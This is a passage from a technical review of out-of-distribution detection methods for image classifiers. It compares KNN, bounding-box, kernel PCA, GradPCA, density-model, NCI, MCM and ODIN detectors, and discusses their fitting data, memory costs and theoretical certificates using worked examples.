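The distance to the k-th neighbour also gives a rough density estimate. If a ball around z must have radius r to reach k of the n stored examples, the density near z is about k/(nV), where V is the ball's volume. A larger r means a lower density, so a threshold on r accepts inputs with a high enough estimated density. A larger k makes the estimate less sensitive to a single odd training image but blurs small clusters. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100 from ten values between 1 and 5,000.

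Using neighbour distances allows the ID region to be curved or split into several pieces, but it still assumes that OOD features lie far from ID features. It also applies one threshold everywhere. A class with thinly spread features has larger neighbour distances than a compact class, so its images are more likely to be wrongly flagged as OOD.

Sun and colleagues support their approach with a statistical test that rejected normality for the features of each class. Such a test can reject normality because of departures too small to affect out-of-distribution detection, especially with thousands of images. Müller and Hein's measurements of lengths and variances are more informative because they show how a poor fit leads to particular errors.

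In a CIFAR-10 test with the same network, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis. The average hides large differences between OOD datasets:

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis FPR95 | KNN FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places | 83.5% | 47.8% |

Mahalanobis did better on three of the five datasets but missed most of the images in the other two. The test doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the Gaussian assumption, because KNN also used normalised features. A second comparison isolates that effect better, because both methods normalise their features. With a contrastively trained network, KNN had an average FPR95 of 11.1%, while SSD+, a Mahalanobis method, had 16.5%.

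On ImageNet the order is different. Across the 44 networks tested by Müller and Hein, the average FPR95 was 48.9% for KNN, 42.5% for Mahalanobis and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. The Gaussian model may be inexact, but it captures how much ID features vary in each direction. KNN does not, so it treats a small deviation in a direction where ID features hardly vary like an equal deviation in any other. Which of these weaknesses matters more seems to depend on the features.

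### Boxes around clusters

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) models each class in more detail than a single ellipsoid does, but without storing individual examples. It divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every monitored quantity in each cluster. These ranges define a box for each cluster.

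To score a new input, the detector checks it against the boxes for the network's predicted class. For each box, it counts the quantities that fall outside their range, and the smallest count is the score. An input that fits entirely in one box scores 0, and a higher score means a less familiar input. Earlier box methods only accepted or rejected an input, so an operator couldn't choose a threshold.

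The monitored quantities include the normalised penultimate-layer features and summaries of earlier convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. The detector summarises each filter by its smallest and largest responses and the share of positions where its response is positive. These summaries depend less on where an object appears in the image than the individual responses do.

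However, a box doesn't capture correlations between features. If two features take the values (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) in a cluster, the box also accepts (0, 2), although the features always rose together in training. The count also doesn't depend on how far a value lies outside its range. A single unusual training image can widen a range, which Yahiaoui and colleagues try to limit by using compact clusters and, optionally, leaving out training images that the network misclassifies.

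### Subspaces and kernels

Spectral methods describe ID data by the directions along which they vary. PCA computes the mean m and covariance matrix of the ID features, then finds the eigenvectors of that matrix. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the features along it. A detector keeps the q directions with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U and measures the part of a new input's features that they leave out:

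e(x) = ‖(h − m) − UUᵀ(h − m)‖

This reconstruction error should be small for ID inputs and large for OOD inputs. Guan and co-authors found that it separated them poorly when applied to penultimate-layer features, and combined it with other scores. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) suggest that a flat subspace cannot separate ID features from OOD features, and look for a non-linear transformation that makes them separable.

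Suppose that normalised ID features form three tight clusters on a circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°. PCA needs both dimensions of the plane to describe them, so it can perfectly reconstruct every point in the plane, including one at 60°, where there are no ID features.

Kernel PCA first applies a transformation Φ and then performs PCA on Φ(h). A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two transformed vectors and so acts as a measure of similarity. Fang and colleagues took their kernels from the KNN detector, which depends on normalisation and on distances between normalised features. Their simpler detector, CoP, normalises the features and applies PCA. The other, CoRP, adds a Gaussian kernel:

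k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

Here a and b are normalised feature vectors, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the circle example, the point at 60° is a distance of 1 from each of the two nearest clusters. With γ = 3, its similarity to each is exp(−3), or about 0.05. Its transformed vector is almost perpendicular to those of the clusters, so PCA reconstructs it badly and the detector can flag it.

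The exact transformation for a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions. Fang and colleagues approximate it with M random features:

φ_i(z) = √(2/M) · cos(ω_i · z + u_i)

Each vector ω_i comes from a normal distribution that depends on γ, and each u_i comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. The inner product of two such feature vectors is then close to the Gaussian kernel, so ordinary PCA on these vectors approximates kernel PCA. Processing a new input requires computing M random features instead of comparing the input with every training image.

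Performance depends heavily on the choice of kernel. A Gaussian kernel without normalisation performed very badly in their experiments. Seleznova and colleagues also found CoRP highly sensitive to γ when they used it as a baseline. A follow-up with the same main title, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), places more of the reference points for its approximation near the edge of the ID region and tries kernels with learnable parameters.

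### GradPCA and the alignment of gradients

GradPCA applies PCA to gradients instead of features. Let f(x) be a single number computed from the logits, and let g(x) be its gradient with respect to P of the network's weights. Adding η g(x) to these weights, for a small positive η, increases f(x) and changes the output for another image x′ by approximately η g(x)·g(x′). The inner product g(x)·g(x′) is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and it measures how much learning from one image affects the output for another.

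Several studies have found that as a classifier trains, the NTK tends to become large for pairs of images in the same class and small for pairs in different classes, a pattern called NTK alignment. A change to the weights that helps the network recognise one truck then helps with other trucks but has little effect on birds. In the ideal case, all images of a class have the same gradient. With C classes, the gradients of all ID images then take only C different values, so they span at most C dimensions even if the network has millions of weights. Theory does not guarantee alignment for every network.

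If ID gradients are nearly the same within each class, the class means should be enough to find the subspace. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Compute the mean gradient g_c of each class and the overall mean ḡ.
2. Form a matrix G with P rows and C columns, whose columns are g_c − ḡ.
3. Find the eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues σ_j of the C × C matrix GᵀG.
4. Convert each v_j with a positive eigenvalue into a direction in gradient space, u_j = G v_j / √σ_j. Keep the leading directions, by default enough to account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, as the columns of U.
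5. Score a new input by the share of its centred gradient's length that lies in their span:

s(x) = ‖UUᵀ(g(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖g(x) − ḡ‖

The conversion in step 4 works because GᵀGv = σv implies GGᵀ(Gv) = σ(Gv). So Gv is an eigenvector of the P × P matrix GGᵀ, and the algorithm can compute it without building that matrix. With CIFAR-10, the algorithm needs the eigenvectors of a 10 × 10 matrix, whereas comparing individual training images would require a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix.

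The score is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the subspace. It equals 1 if the gradient lies in the subspace and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Seleznova and colleagues preferred the angle to the reconstruction error because Guan and colleagues had found angles more informative.

Take an invented network with three weights and two classes, whose mean gradients are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The overall mean is (2, 2, 0), and the columns of G are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). GᵀG has one nonzero eigenvalue, 4, which gives the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. Four possible inputs then have these scores:

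| Gradient | Centred gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 0.9, 0.2) | (1.1, −1.1, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| (2.5, 2.2, 1) | (0.5, 0.2, 1) | 0.19 |
| (12, −8, 0) | (10, −10, 0) | 1 |
| (2.1, 2.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0 |

The detector accepts the gradient close to a class mean and, with any threshold above 0.19, flags the gradient that points mostly along the third weight. But it also gives a perfect score to (12, −8, 0), which is much farther from the overall mean than either class is. A subspace extends indefinitely, so GradPCA's score depends on the direction of a deviation but not its size.

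How much information the gradient adds to the features depends on which weights it covers. By default, Seleznova and colleagues use only the weights of the classifier layer, where the gradient of a logit with respect to its own weights is the feature vector h. They define f as the average logit in their experimental setup but as the largest logit in their description of the method. If f is the average logit, the gradient consists of C copies of h/C (apart from constant entries for the biases), and GradPCA gives the same scores as PCA on the class means of h. If f is the largest logit, the gradient contains h in the position of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere.

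In both cases h determines the gradient completely, so an OOD input whose features match those of an ID input also matches its gradient, however many dimensions the gradient has. This weakens the argument that gradients are harder to match than features, at least for the default version. Gradients with respect to earlier layers can contain more information, and Seleznova and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 when they included many more weights.

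### The certificate and its conditions

The theorem by Seleznova and colleagues in the previous section, that an input is OOD if its gradient lies outside the exact ID subspace, has a short proof. Let M be the average of g gᵀ over the ID distribution, and let v be the component of g(x) orthogonal to the subspace that ID gradients span. Then Mv = 0, so the average of (v·g)² over ID inputs is vᵀMv = 0. But v·g(x) = ‖v‖² > 0, and if the gradient is continuous near x, then v·g is also positive for inputs close to x. If x belonged to the ID support, those inputs would have positive probability and the average could not be zero, so x is OOD.

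In practice we have only an estimate of M. A second theorem allows for this, on the condition that M has exactly C nonzero eigenvalues. Let L be the smallest of them, and suppose that the estimated matrix changes the result for any vector of length 1 by at most e, which is smaller than L. Let r(x) be the squared length of g(x) after projection onto the estimate's top C eigenvectors, divided by its squared length before projection. The input is guaranteed to be OOD if

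r(x) < 1 − 2e/(L − e)

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an error of size e can tilt the estimated subspace, so the tilt changes r(x) by at most 2e/(L − e). If r(x) is below the bound, its exact value must be below 1, so part of the gradient lies outside the ID subspace.

With L = 1 and e = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.895. The theorem therefore certifies an input with 85% of its squared length in the subspace as OOD, but not one with 92%. The bound falls to 0.78 when e = 0.1 and to 0.5 when e = 0.2. When e is L/3 or more, the bound is zero or negative, and the theorem certifies nothing because r(x) cannot be negative. A single direction with little ID variance is enough to make L small and the certificate useless.

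GradPCA departs from the theorem in several ways, such as estimating the subspace from class means, while M is an average over individual inputs. In practice, gradients vary within classes, so M may have more than C nonzero eigenvalues, which would violate the theorem's condition.

The algorithm also subtracts the overall mean, a step that is not part of the theorem. In the example with three weights, the gradient (2.1, 2.1, 0) lies in the plane that the two class means span, so the theorem gives no reason to call the input OOD. After centring, GradPCA gives it a score of 0, the lowest possible.

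Another difference is that GradPCA's score is an unsquared ratio, so it has to be squared before it is compared with the bound. A score of 0.9, for example, corresponds to r = 0.81. Comparing the unsquared score would only miss some certified inputs, whereas using class means and centring can produce flags that the theorem doesn't support.

Applying the certificate also requires values for e and L. Seleznova and colleagues derive a bound on the sampling error that shrinks as the number of ID samples grows, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a usable threshold by itself. The theorems give a reason to expect spectral methods to work when ID data have low rank, but they don't certify the individual inputs that GradPCA flags at an ordinary threshold.

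Seleznova and colleagues reject logits as a space for spectral detection for the same reason. Training pushes the logits of each class towards a vector with a high value for that class and low values elsewhere. With three classes, these vectors might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which span the whole three-dimensional space, so an OOD input cannot fall outside the ID subspace. Centring leaves one direction outside the ID subspace, in which all the logits rise or fall together, but that is only one direction out of C.

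Penultimate-layer features usually have many more dimensions than there are classes, at least on CIFAR. In well-trained networks, these features often cluster around their class means, leaving many directions unused. This clustering, called neural collapse, is weaker in earlier layers. Seleznova and colleagues expect gradients to be more dependable, mainly because they cite evidence that NTK alignment occurs more often than neural collapse.

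### Density models of whole images

A generative model can also learn a density p(x) for whole images without a classifier, and a detector can then flag images with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

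Part of their explanation is that SVHN images have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less. A Gaussian model shows how lower variance can raise the density. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, and the model treats them as independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared pixel values. That sum is about 3,072 for ID images and about 1,536 for OOD images with mean 0 and variance 0.5, so the OOD images' log density is higher by about 768.

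The density is highest at the centre, but almost all ID images lie about 55 units away, because there is far more volume at that distance. A high density at a point therefore doesn't mean that ID images are common there. The Mahalanobis detector has the same weakness in principle, because it gives its best score to features exactly at a class mean, where very few ID features lie if there are many dimensions.

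Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, responded by changing the score. They argued that background statistics can dominate an image's likelihood and obscure the content that matters. They trained a second model on randomly perturbed inputs, in which the background statistics remain but much of the meaningful structure is gone, and subtracted its log density:

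s(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models treat the background alike, its contribution cancels.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the failures more plausibly come from errors in the learned density than from density being the wrong score. An accurate model of CIFAR-10 should give house numbers almost no density, since such images don't occur in CIFAR-10. The low-variance images in the Gaussian example, however, are in the ID support, so they would count as ID under the support definition. On this view, the main problem is that a model can be badly wrong where it had no training data, and even a small estimation error can cause detection to fail.

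Relative Mahalanobis, which Ren and co-authors proposed in 2021 for near-OOD detection, applies a similar subtraction to a classifier's features. It fits one additional Gaussian to the features of all classes together and subtracts the squared distance under that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. In tests by Müller and Hein, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 41.8% on unnormalised features but raised it from 34.9% to 38.9% on normalised features. The subtraction may have been compensating for a poor Gaussian fit, which would explain why it no longer helped once normalisation improved the fit.

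## Why do regularity-based methods need a training stage, and what does it cost?

A regularity-based detector compares inputs with class means, subspaces or stored examples, which must be computed before it can flag anything. Seleznova and colleagues call this the training stage and write that regularity-based methods "usually" require one. The term is easy to misread because researchers use "training" for at least five activities that require very different amounts of resources.

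### Five activities called training

| Activity | What it determines | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier | The network's weights | Labelled ID images |
| Fitting the detector | What the detector compares inputs with | ID images, sometimes with labels |
| Retraining to shape the features | The network's weights, chosen to make detection easier | Labelled ID images, sometimes with OOD images |
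| Training or tuning on auxiliary outliers | The network's weights or the detector's settings | Real or synthetic OOD examples |
| Setting the threshold | One cut-off | Held-out ID images |

Only the fitting stage matters when comparing the two families. Both rely on a trained classifier and a threshold, and both include methods that retrain the network or use outliers.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "training-driven" for methods that retrain the classifier. SIREN, for example, trains the network to concentrate the normalised features z of each class c around a direction p_c. The density of these features is proportional to exp(κ p_c · z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. CIDER builds on SIREN and also widens the angles between the directions of different classes. Both are regularity-based methods that change how the classifier learns. KNN has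 a fitting stage but can use an existing classifier unchanged, so it is training-agnostic in this sense.

"Post-hoc" is similarly ambiguous. Seleznova and colleagues apply it to confidence-based methods because these don't estimate the structure of ID data. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) apply it to any detector that is independent of the classifier's training, including those that store training features. An operator therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a detector needs ID data.

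Methods whose main model comes from ID data can also use outliers. For example, Lee and colleagues used validation images that included OOD ones to tune the weights that combine the layers of their full Mahalanobis detector, so its FPR95 of 3.6% on SVHN depended on OOD examples.

Seleznova and colleagues tried three values of γ for the CoRP baseline and kept the one that did best on ImageNet, a choice that also requires OOD images. For GradPCA, they recommend choosing layers by experiment. With a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-10, gradients from the third block of layers gave an average AUROC of 96.4%, while those from the second gave 54.4%. In their other CIFAR-10 network, the fourth block did best. ID data are enough to compute a subspace for any block, but not to tell directly which block separates OOD inputs.

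### Why a detector needs a reference

A regularity-based score measures a departure, and a departure needs something to depart from. We can write the score as

s(x) = −D(φ(x), r)

where φ(x) is the input's features or gradient, r is a reference and D measures the difference between them. The network computes φ(x) from the input. It doesn't generally provide r.

The earlier two-feature example shows why regularity-based methods need a training stage. Its class means were (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and its logits were 1.5·x1 and −1.5·x1. Suppose instead that ID inputs average 6 on the second feature, so that the class means are (1.5, 6) and (−1.5, 6). The best classifier has the same logits, because the second feature still doesn't help separate the classes. An input at (1.5, 6) now lies on a class mean, whereas its squared distance from the nearest mean was 36 before. The input, the network's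 weights and the confidence are the same in both cases, so we can't determine from them alone whether the input is familiar. A few ID examples would let us distinguish the two cases, because their second feature would average about 0 or about 6.

Fitting a regularity-based detector determines how it ranks images. Operators of confidence-based detectors also use ID images, to set the threshold, but this doesn't change the ranking. We can calculate the AUROC of MSP without choosing a threshold, whereas the Mahalanobis detector can't score any images until we have estimated its means and covariance matrix.

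Setting a threshold also needs far less data. If the threshold accepts 95% of 1,000 held-out ID images, the standard error of that percentage is about 0.7 percentage points. The images should be separate from those used for fitting, especially with KNN. A stored image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so using stored images would make the threshold too strict for new ones.

The argument applies to a detector that evaluates each input separately. A detector that receives many inputs can compare them with one another, so the inputs help provide the reference. This works only if the detector can identify which inputs are ID or if we can assume that most are. Lu and colleagues place detectors that use test inputs to improve in a separate category, test-time methods.

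### What each method estimates

| Detector | What the fitting stage computes | Uses class labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | A mean for each class and one covariance matrix | Yes |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one mean and covariance for all images together | Yes |
| KNN | The normalised features of every stored image | No |
| Bounding boxes | Clusters within each class, and the range of each monitored quantity | Yes |
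| CoP and CoRP | The leading directions of the transformed features | No |
| GradPCA | The mean gradient of each class, and the leading directions among these means | Yes |
| Generative density models | The weights of a second network | No |

Fitting most of these methods requires only computing averages and doing some matrix algebra. The exception is a generative density model, which requires training another neural network.

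Sun (2023) calls KNN non-parametric in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*. But KNN still depends on in-distribution (ID) data, and more directly than the other methods do, because it compares each input with the ID examples themselves.

Fitting the detector to the classifier's own labelled training set requires no extra labelling. An operator who wants to fit it to newer, unlabelled images would need to label them or, as Seleznova and colleagues suggest, use pseudo-labels or clusters instead. The classifier's predictions could serve as pseudo-labels, but each wrong prediction would add an image to the wrong class mean.

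GradPCA-Batch, a variant that Seleznova and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, finds directions from the gradients of individual images, so it doesn't need class means. However, it has to store a gradient for each of N images and decompose an N × N matrix.

### When the reference comes from somewhere else

A detector can avoid some of this fitting if a suitable reference already exists. Liu and Qin found one in the last layer of the classifier, using neural collapse, the clustering of features mentioned earlier. Papyan and co-authors described the full pattern in 2020. When training continues after the network classifies all its training images correctly, four things tend to happen:

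- The penultimate-layer features of each class converge on the class mean.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and spread out at equal angles around it. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so three classes lie 120° apart.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as the class mean, as seen from the overall mean.
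- The classifier's choice becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The first and third of these patterns give the detector its reference. Let m be the overall mean of the training features and μ_c the mean of class c. If h approaches μ_c, and μ_c − m lines up with the weight vector w_c, then

h − m → λ w_c, where λ = ‖μ_c − m‖ / ‖w_c‖

So the classifier's weights already contain the direction in which the features of each class should lie, and the detector has no need to estimate it from images. Liu and Qin's Neural Collapse Inspired detector (NCI) takes the predicted class c and computes

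s(x) = w_c · (h − m) / ‖h − m‖

This is the cosine of the angle between the centred features and w_c, multiplied by the length of w_c. A classifier's weights don't contain m, so NCI still needs a pass over ID images to estimate it. Centring is important because it can change the angle considerably. For example, if m is (10, 10) and w_c is (1, 0), an ID feature vector of (12, 10) makes an angle of about 40° with w_c before centring and 0° after it.

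The full version of NCI adds α‖h‖₁, the sum of the features' absolute values scaled by α, because OOD features often lie closer to the origin. Liu and Qin choose α using images of random Gaussian noise as synthetic outliers. NCI therefore has a very small fitting stage, and its full version also requires some tuning on outliers.

Complete neural collapse requires prolonged training, but Liu and Qin argue that a trend towards it is enough. After 50 passes through the training data, their method detected SVHN images on a CIFAR-10 network with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence. They acknowledge that features cluster less clearly in some networks, such as an ImageNet ResNet-50, which is one reason they add the second term.

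Seleznova and colleagues tested NCI without that term. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 85.1% with a pretrained network and 81.8% with one trained on CIFAR-100 alone, compared with 90.7% and 83.7% for Mahalanobis. On ImageNet, NCI scored 74.4% and 77.3% with the corresponding networks, and Mahalanobis scored 74.7% and 43.6%. The two scores differ in more than their reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reference's effect, but it shows that estimating class means and a covariance matrix from data doesn't always improve detection.

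SIREN is designed to learn its reference during the classifier's training. The network learns the class directions and κ together with its features, so Lu and colleagues point out that the score is available after training without separate estimation. SIREN avoids a fitting stage only by changing the classifier's training, which takes much more compute than fitting.

Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and co-authors introduced in 2022, takes its reference from the names of the classes. It uses CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions collected from the web to give matching pairs similar vectors. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SeTAR*, describe how MCM turns each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and computes its text vector. If s_c is the cosine between an image's vector and that of class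 c, the score is

s(x) = max_c exp(s_c/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

The constant T controls how strongly the score responds to differences between the cosines. Ranking inputs requires no ID images, but setting the usual threshold does.

MCM's softmax keeps only the differences between cosines, so the score doesn't purely measure distance from the reference. An image with cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 gets the same score as one with 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, although the second matches every class less well. A class name can also be a poor reference. "Crane", for example, could mean a bird or a machine, and Li and colleagues note that ID images may differ from CLIP's training data.

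Li and colleagues' own method, SeTAR, is more difficult to classify. They call it training-free, and Seleznova and colleagues list it among spectral, regularity-based methods. It simplifies CLIP's weight matrices by writing each matrix W as a sum

W = σ_1 u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2v_2ᵀ + …

with the largest values of σ first, and dropping some of the smallest terms. The idea is that the large terms hold what CLIP needs to recognise ID classes. After this change, SeTAR scores inputs with MCM or a similar method.

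SeTAR chooses how many terms to drop by searching 24 layers one at a time, first in the image encoder and then in the text encoder. In each layer, it tries reducing one matrix by 5% to 40%, in steps of five points, and keeps a reduction only if it lowers a loss on a validation set of ID images. This takes at most 192 evaluations after the first, while testing every combination would take about 8 × 10²². The loss combines a measure of how well CLIP classifies the ID images with a term that pushes the features of irrelevant regions, such as backgrounds, away from the class names.

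SeTAR is "training-free" in the sense that it doesn't update weights by gradient descent. It still uses ID images to search for a lasting change to the network, and on ImageNet this search reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 43.1% to 40.2%. Its spectral step decomposes weights instead of features or gradients, so it doesn't describe the region that ID features occupy.

A regularity-based detector needs a reference. Fitting is the most common way to obtain it, but as these exceptions show, classifier weights or class names can provide part or all of it.

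### Time and memory

Seleznova and colleagues fitted GradPCA in about 2 minutes on CIFAR-10, 10 minutes on CIFAR-100 and 90 minutes on ImageNet, using a ResNetV2-50 and one RTX A6000 graphics card. They compare this to a single pass through the data during classifier training, which normally takes many passes.

The times are not proportional to the number of images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but GradPCA took 2.4 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the difference, because ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 but took only about 4 milliseconds per image. The figures are therefore best read as rough times for one implementation.

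Memory can be a bigger constraint. The table shows how much each detector stores for a network with 2,048 penultimate-layer features, assuming each number takes four bytes.

| What the detector stores | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| KNN, all training images | 410 MB | 10.5 GB |
| KNN, 10,000 training images | 82 MB | 82 MB |
| Mahalanobis, class means and covariance | 17 MB | 25 MB |
| GradPCA, one direction per class | 0.8 MB | 8.2 GB |
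| NCI, overall mean | 8 KB | 8 KB |

Storing fewer images reduces the memory and computation KNN needs but changes its results. Seleznova and colleagues stored 10,000 images and used the tenth-nearest neighbour. On ImageNet, 10,000 images is about one in 128 of the training images, so the tenth neighbour is roughly as far away as the 1,280th would be if all of them were stored. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, so the tenth neighbour of an ordinary ID image may lie at the edge of its class or in another class. This could make KNN look worse on ImageNet than it would with more stored images.

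GradPCA's memory use grows with the square of the number of classes. With C classes, it stores up to C directions, each with about 2,048 × C entries because it covers the weights of the whole classifier layer. Seleznova and colleagues give a worst case of 7.5 GB on ImageNet and 78 MB on CIFAR-100, which roughly agrees with this formula. Their CIFAR-10 figure, 7.8 MB, looks ten times too high, because going from 10 to 100 classes should increase the memory a hundredfold, but their figures increase only tenfold.

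The actual requirement on ImageNet was lower, because keeping 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues took only 432 directions for one network and 568 for the other. Keeping 90% reduced these to 132 and 221, and average AUROC fell from 90.2% to 87.5% for the first network and from 82.1% to 80.6% for the second.

Much of this storage may also be unnecessary. When GradPCA uses the average logit, its gradients are just the features repeated once per class. Storing one copy would reduce the ImageNet worst case from 8.2 GB to about 8 MB without changing the scores, though this wouldn't work for gradients from earlier layers.

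### How many images does fitting need?

GradPCA seems to need far fewer images than ImageNet provides. With a random tenth of the training set, or about 128 images per class, its average AUROC on one network was 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for the full set. If fitting time is proportional to the number of images, fitting would take about nine minutes instead of 90. GradPCA-Batch also gained little from more images on CIFAR-10, where increasing its sample from 1,000 to 5,000 images raised AUROC from 99.0% to 99.3% with one network and from 93.2% to 93.6% with the other.

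Seleznova and colleagues' sampling theorem gives a much more pessimistic picture. In the notation of the earlier certificate, M is the average of g gᵀ, L is its smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and e is the error in the estimate of M. If no gradient is longer than R, then with N independent ID inputs and probability at least 1 − δ, the proof gives

e ≤ K R² √(ln(N/δ) / N)

where K is an unspecified constant. As with the certificate, e has to be small compared with L. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so long gradients don't in themselves require more images.

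The number of classes matters more. The eigenvalues of M add up to at most R², so the smallest of C nonzero eigenvalues can't exceed R²/C. Suppose we set K to 1 for illustration and want the bound on e to be at most a tenth of L with 95% probability. Even in the best case, this requires about 150,000 images for ten classes and 2.5 billion for 1,000 classes. GradPCA worked well with far fewer, so the theorem is too loose for an operator to use when deciding how many images to collect.

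The printed theorem also multiplies e by 2/L, a factor that doesn't follow from its proof. With that factor, multiplying all gradients by the same constant would change the bound but not the scores.

For Mahalanobis, we can calculate the error that comes from using too few images. If the Gaussian model is correct and the covariance is known, an ID input's squared distance from its true class mean averages d, the number of features. If the mean is estimated from n images, the average rises to d(1 + 1/n). With 2,048 features, the squared distance from the true mean averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. Estimating the mean from 1,280 images adds 1.6 to that average, while estimating it from ten adds about 205, more than three standard deviations.

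If the classes were well separated, and one had ten images for fitting while every other class had 1,280, a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the other classes would flag about nine in ten images from the rare class as out-of-distribution. The total number of images would seem ample, and averaging test results over all classes would mostly hide the problem.

The shared covariance matrix also requires a minimum number of images. With N images in C classes, its rank is at most N − C, so the detector can invert it only if N − C is at least the number of features. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, that means at least 3,048 images, and a reliable estimate needs many more.

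### Contaminated fitting data

A fitting stage treats every image as in-distribution, so OOD images in the fitting set can cause the detector to accept similar ones. How much harm they do depends on how the method summarises the data.

Suppose each class has 1,000 fitting images, and ten of them are OOD images 20 standard deviations from the class mean in the same direction. These ten images move the Mahalanobis detector's estimate of the mean by only 0.2 standard deviations, but raise its estimate of the variance in that direction from 1 to about 5. An OOD input five standard deviations from the true mean should have a squared distance of 25 in that direction, but the detector now gives it about 4.6.

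A PCA detector may do worse. If the extra variance brings the contaminated direction into the subspace that the detector keeps, an OOD input can lie any distance along that direction without increasing the reconstruction error. With KNN, the effect depends on k. If the ten OOD images lie close together and k is 5, the detector accepts new inputs near them. If k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour must come from outside the group, so those inputs still look distant.

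Contamination can also affect the threshold in either family. Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of the held-out images, and 2% of those images are OOD and all score below it. The threshold then rejects only about 3% of the ID images, so it is looser than intended and lets more OOD inputs through.

### Refitting when the classifier changes

The reference works only with the network weights it was computed from, because a feature or gradient has meaning only within the network that produced it. Suppose a class has a mean of (10, 0) in a network with two features, and retraining swaps the two features along with their last-layer weights. Every logit stays the same, so MSP is unaffected. But images of that class now lie near (0, 10), about 14 units from the stored mean, so a distance detector would flag them as out-of-distribution.

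Ordinary retraining changes features in more complicated ways and also shifts confidence scores, so an operator should reset the threshold of any detector. A regularity-based detector also needs refitting, so GradPCA's implementation takes a specific set of weights as input to its fitting stage.

Detection performance can vary between networks even when the detector is refitted to each one. Seleznova and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds and fitted GradPCA to each network. The networks had nearly identical accuracy, but GradPCA's average AUROC ranged from 86.2% to 89.8% and its FPR95 from 53.9% to 64.3%.

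Refitting also requires continued access to ID images, which may be harder to get than computing time. Someone who downloads a classifier without its training data can compute MSP scores immediately, but has to collect ID images before fitting Mahalanobis, KNN or GradPCA. If these images come from a narrower range of conditions than the original training data, the detector may flag inputs that the classifier learned to handle.

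## How do abnormality-based methods work, and what data do they still need?

Many abnormality-based detectors can score images as soon as the classifier is trained, because they use only the network's response to each input. MSP uses the oldest signal, the network's confidence.

### Confidence and ODIN

The idea behind MSP is that training raises the probability of the correct class on ID images. Training doesn't directly raise any class's probability on images of other classes, so the network should usually be less confident about them.

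Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this also held for text, but less reliably when the unfamiliar text resembled the training data. They trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, then tested it on tweets and weblogs. MSP separated words in tweets from words in newspapers with an AUROC of 80%. The AUROC was only 61% for words in weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers, and the network's average confidence on them was 93%.

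Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to MSP and called the result ODIN. One is to divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

When T is large, the exponentials become almost linear. With C classes, the top probability is then approximately

p_max(x; T) ≈ 1 / (C − G/T), where G = Σ_j (z_max − z_j)

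So the ranking depends on G, the sum of the gaps between the largest logit and the others. At T = 1, by contrast, the result depends mostly on the closest rivals. Two invented images with four classes show the difference:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | G | Top probability at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 0, 0 | 73.1% | 17 | 25.11% |
| 5, 2, 2, 2 | 87.0% | 9 | 25.06% |

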